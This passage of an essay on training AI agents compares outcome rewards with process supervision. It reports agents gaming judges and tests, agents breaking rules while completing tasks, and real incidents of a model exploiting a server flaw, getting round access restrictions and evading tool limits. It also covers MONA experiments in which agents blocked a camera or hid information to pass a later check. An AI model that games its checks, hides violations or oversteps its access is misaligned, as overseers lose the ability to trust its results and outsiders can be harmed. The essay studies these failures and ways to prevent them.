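Step judges have failed in this way in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with GRPO to raise its score from a step judge. When researchers rephrased its responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the apparent improvement came from wording that the judge scored highly. In another experiment, a small model's accuracy on the GSM8K school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a step judge supplied its reward. Similarly, the shopping agent in the previous section earned higher step scores while buying fewer of the right products.

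The weakness lies in learned judges, whether they score steps or final results, as with DeepSeek's objection to step reward models. For the travel claim, having a program read the cost code directly from the database probably matters more than when the program reads it.

The two kinds of reward can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the second experiment, the researchers avoided the collapse by consulting the step judge only when every attempt in a group had failed the final check. Plain GRPO learns nothing from those groups, so the judge added information that the final check could not provide. Restricting the judge to those groups also gave the model much less opportunity to exploit the judge.

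## What a correct final result leaves out

Even if the checker for the travel claim makes no mistakes and the agent never tries to fool it, the employee could be unhappy with a claim that passes, for example because the agent read private e-mails while preparing it. The last premise of the argument for outcome rewards, that the checker's conditions capture what people want, can therefore be false even when the claim meets every condition.

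### Patches that pass the tests but wouldn't be merged

An open-source project adopts a change only when a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, merges it. SWE-bench replaces that decision with tests. To compare the two, METR (2026) gave four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified 296 patches written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they would any other contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

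Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also had them review 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores after this adjustment and 35 points below without it. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% were good enough to merge, or 33% after the adjustment. By that calculation, about four in ten passing patches fell short of the human standard. In its own summary, METR puts the share at roughly half.

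Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Better tests could catch these false passes. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which no test of behavior would catch. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. All five models are now old. Acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this trend is weak, and the difference depends on which models are included.

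The changes were small too, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. In an earlier METR study, where changes averaged more than 500 lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but reviewers found none of its work ready to merge. This is a tiny sample of an old model's work, but it would make sense for the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge to grow with the size of the change, because a longer change has more parts that could be left undone.

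One response is to grade quality directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that a maintainer writes. The rubric covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, a clean build and style, and the project's conventions.

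FrontierCode still scores outcomes, since it grades the finished change and not how the agent wrote it. A developer who wants better code can therefore keep a single reward at the end and add conditions to the check. But a maintainer has to write a rubric for every task, and some qualities are hard to judge at the time of grading, such as whether a change will make the next one more difficult.

### Correct results from bad conduct

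Suppose the agent can't find the hotel receipt, so it opens the messages in the mailbox one by one until it does, including a letter from the employee's doctor. Or suppose the company requires agents to ask the employee before submitting a claim, and the agent doesn't. The claim can meet all five conditions in either case.

Benchmarks that also check conduct find many cases where agents complete a task but break rules along the way. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches rules to tasks in business web applications, such as getting the user's consent before an irreversible action. For the three agents tested, the average rate of completing tasks without breaking a rule was less than two thirds of the overall completion rate.

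*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rescored runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that grades mainly by comparing databases. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of passing runs involved a violation, such as ignoring company policy or giving the customer unfaithful information. Disqualifying these runs changed the ranking of the models and sharply lowered how often they succeeded on all four attempts at a task.

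These percentages don't show how much harm the violations would do. Skipping a confirmation that the customer would have given anyway is a minor fault, but giving out another customer's address is serious. A company would want to know which violations an agent commits as well as how many.

Agents have also misbehaved outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of cases:

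- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

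The restricted data are the clearest example of what a check of the result can miss, because they are equally accurate whether or not the agent had permission to read them. A form submitted on a real website leaves a trace outside the test environment, so a comparison of the test's own records wouldn't find it. These cases show that agents sometimes break rules in ways that affect outsiders while working on ordinary assignments, although a collection like this can't show how common the behavior is.

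### Work that is hard to check

Some work has no final check that is both quick and reliable. Naam points out that this biases benchmarks, because designers who need a program to decide success or failure tend to choose clear-cut tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks to METR's suite in November 2026. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

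Newer models are better at this work. METR calls Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than producing an evaluation that METR would actually use. But Faisal notes that with only a few judgement tasks, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. In Todd's view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Todd allows that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average. METR's results fit Todd's argument, since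 models were worse at judgement but had improved within a year. They also fit a more pessimistic view, because nobody knows how far "borderline above the bar" is from useful.

OpenAI has measured how agents do on work that its own researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often agents succeed without anyone stepping in:

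| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the increase could come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. The estimates also depend on how OpenAI judges success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November estimates use the same method, they mostly cover work that someone could check. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

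The averages also combine very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Such code can usually be tested, so a lack of good checks can't be the only reason agents fail at real work. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

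Tasks like METR's evaluation design are hard to use for outcome-based training. Experts have to read each proposal and may not know whether it is useful until they have run it for weeks. By comparison, training R1-Zero required millions of graded responses. A judge model could grade the proposals instead, but it would need the judgement that the agent lacks.

### The safety case for supervising the process

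Some safety researchers conclude that people should supervise how AI systems work as well as what they produce. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They favor building systems that work in steps people can understand, and supervising those steps. In one of their examples, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They could not launch hundreds of telescopes and keep the design that worked.

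They start from the claim that many important results come too late to learn from. A government can't wait 20 years to find out whether an AI system's policy advice was good and then train the system on the answer, but people can assess the evidence and reasoning behind the advice now. Todd would reply that a system can learn to reason on problems with quick answers and apply the skill to slower ones. This probably works to some extent, but relying on it for advice that nobody can check is risky.

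Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that a powerful system trained on a measured outcome will find ways to raise the measure without doing what people wanted. Later evidence of reward hacking supports them. But a system can also exploit a judge of its steps, as the shopping agent did. Supervising the process is safer only if the overseer can recognize bad steps even when the agent is under pressure to make them look good.

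The argument assumes that a reviewer can judge individual steps, which is easier for some steps than others. A reviewer can see at once that opening the doctor's letter was unnecessary. Judging a search through old reports at step 139 of a long task is much harder, and steps that each look reasonable can still add up to a bad plan.

Finally, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that work on process supervision should start early, because they worry that developers will find it hard to change once they have built their systems around outcomes. Developers have since made heavy use of outcome rewards. This fits the prediction, but it may also have a simpler explanation, which is that outcome rewards work well wherever results can be checked.

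Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method, MONA, that acts on some of these concerns. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it with the immediate reward and an overseer's approval $v_t$, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T, \qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + v_t.$$

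Suppose an agent saves a forged receipt in the mailbox at step 2 and attaches it at step 6, and the checker accepts it. If the only reward comes at the end, training makes both steps more likely. Under MONA, step 2 gets no credit for the later success, so the agent learns to forge the receipt only if the overseer approves of forging it.

The researchers tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution, and its reward depended on whether the solution passed its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera with a box so it could push more boxes into the hole. In the third, a model summarized loan applications and learned to hide information about the applicant's nationality in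 the summary, where it could influence a later decision. MONA prevented the unwanted plan in each case.

However, MONA may make the agent less capable. An outcome reward can reinforce a good plan that nobody thought of, but MONA reinforces a preparatory step only if the overseer sees its value. An overseer who doesn't know that a request can succeed despite an error message might see no reason to list the open claims. The agent would then get no credit for finding the duplicate until someone explained the problem to the overseer. The experiments were much too short to show how much ability the agent would lose over 300 steps.

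MONA also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a fault within a single step. It gives little protection if the overseer is a model trained to predict the final reward, because that model would learn to approve forged receipts if they usually led to a pass.

### Adding conduct to the final check

Less drastically, a developer can keep the outcome reward and add rules of conduct to the check. The fifth condition on the travel claim, that nothing else in the system has changed, already restricts some of the agent's conduct.

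A before-and-after comparison of the records tests this condition but misses anything that the agent did and then reversed. Suppose the harness also keeps a log of every record that the agent opened, created, changed or deleted. The log exists when the episode ends, so a program can check it together with the claim:

| What the agent did | Before-and-after comparison of claims | Check of the log |
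|---|---|---|
| Left the duplicate claim in the system | Fails | Fails |
| Created the duplicate and deleted it | Passes | Passes, if the rule lets agents delete claims they created |
| Deleted a colleague's claim, then restored an exact copy | Passes | Fails |
| Opened the doctor's letter | Passes | Fails, if a rule covers that letter |

Checking the log catches more misconduct, but only with carefully written rules. A ban on deletions would fail the earlier ten-step episode, in which the agent was right to delete claim 118. The rule has to allow an agent to delete claims it created. The log must also show that the request in step 3 created claim 118, even though the agent received an error message.

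Private mail is harder to cover. A message titled "Leeds" might contain the hotel receipt or a personal conversation, and the agent has to open it to find out. Whether opening it was acceptable depends on what information the agent had at the time and whether there was a better place to look. Someone would have to judge that step in context, which brings back much of the difficulty of process rewards.

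A final check also comes too late to prevent harm. During training, it doesn't matter much if the agent sends the doctor's letter to a simulated approver. In a live system, a score of zero doesn't undo the harm once the message is sent, so the company also needs permissions that block such actions.

Even with clear rules, the check has to detect most violations. Suppose an agent that respects private mail files a correct claim 40% of the time, while one that reads everything always succeeds. The reward is 1 for a correct claim, 0 for a failed one, and $-c$ whenever the check finds a violation. If the check finds only 10% of violations, reading everything earns an average of

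$$0.9 - 0.1c.$$

With no false alarms, the penalty $c$ must be greater than 5 before respecting private mail earns more. Now suppose the check also wrongly accuses 5% of the attempts that obeyed the rules. Those attempts then earn an average of

$$0.95 \times 0.4 - 0.05c = 0.38 - 0.05c.$$

An honest attempt earns more on average than reading everything only if the penalty $c$ is greater than 10.4. Above that, the average reward for an honest attempt is below zero, so no penalty makes it the best choice, because an agent that does nothing would do better, assuming the check doesn't flag that agent too.

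If the check instead finds half of the violations, a penalty of 1 is enough. Reading everything then earns 0 on average, while an honest attempt earns 0.33. Better detection therefore helps in a way that heavier punishment can't. Detection depends on a complete log that the agent can't edit, since an agent that can hide its violations could learn to hide them instead of obeying the rules.
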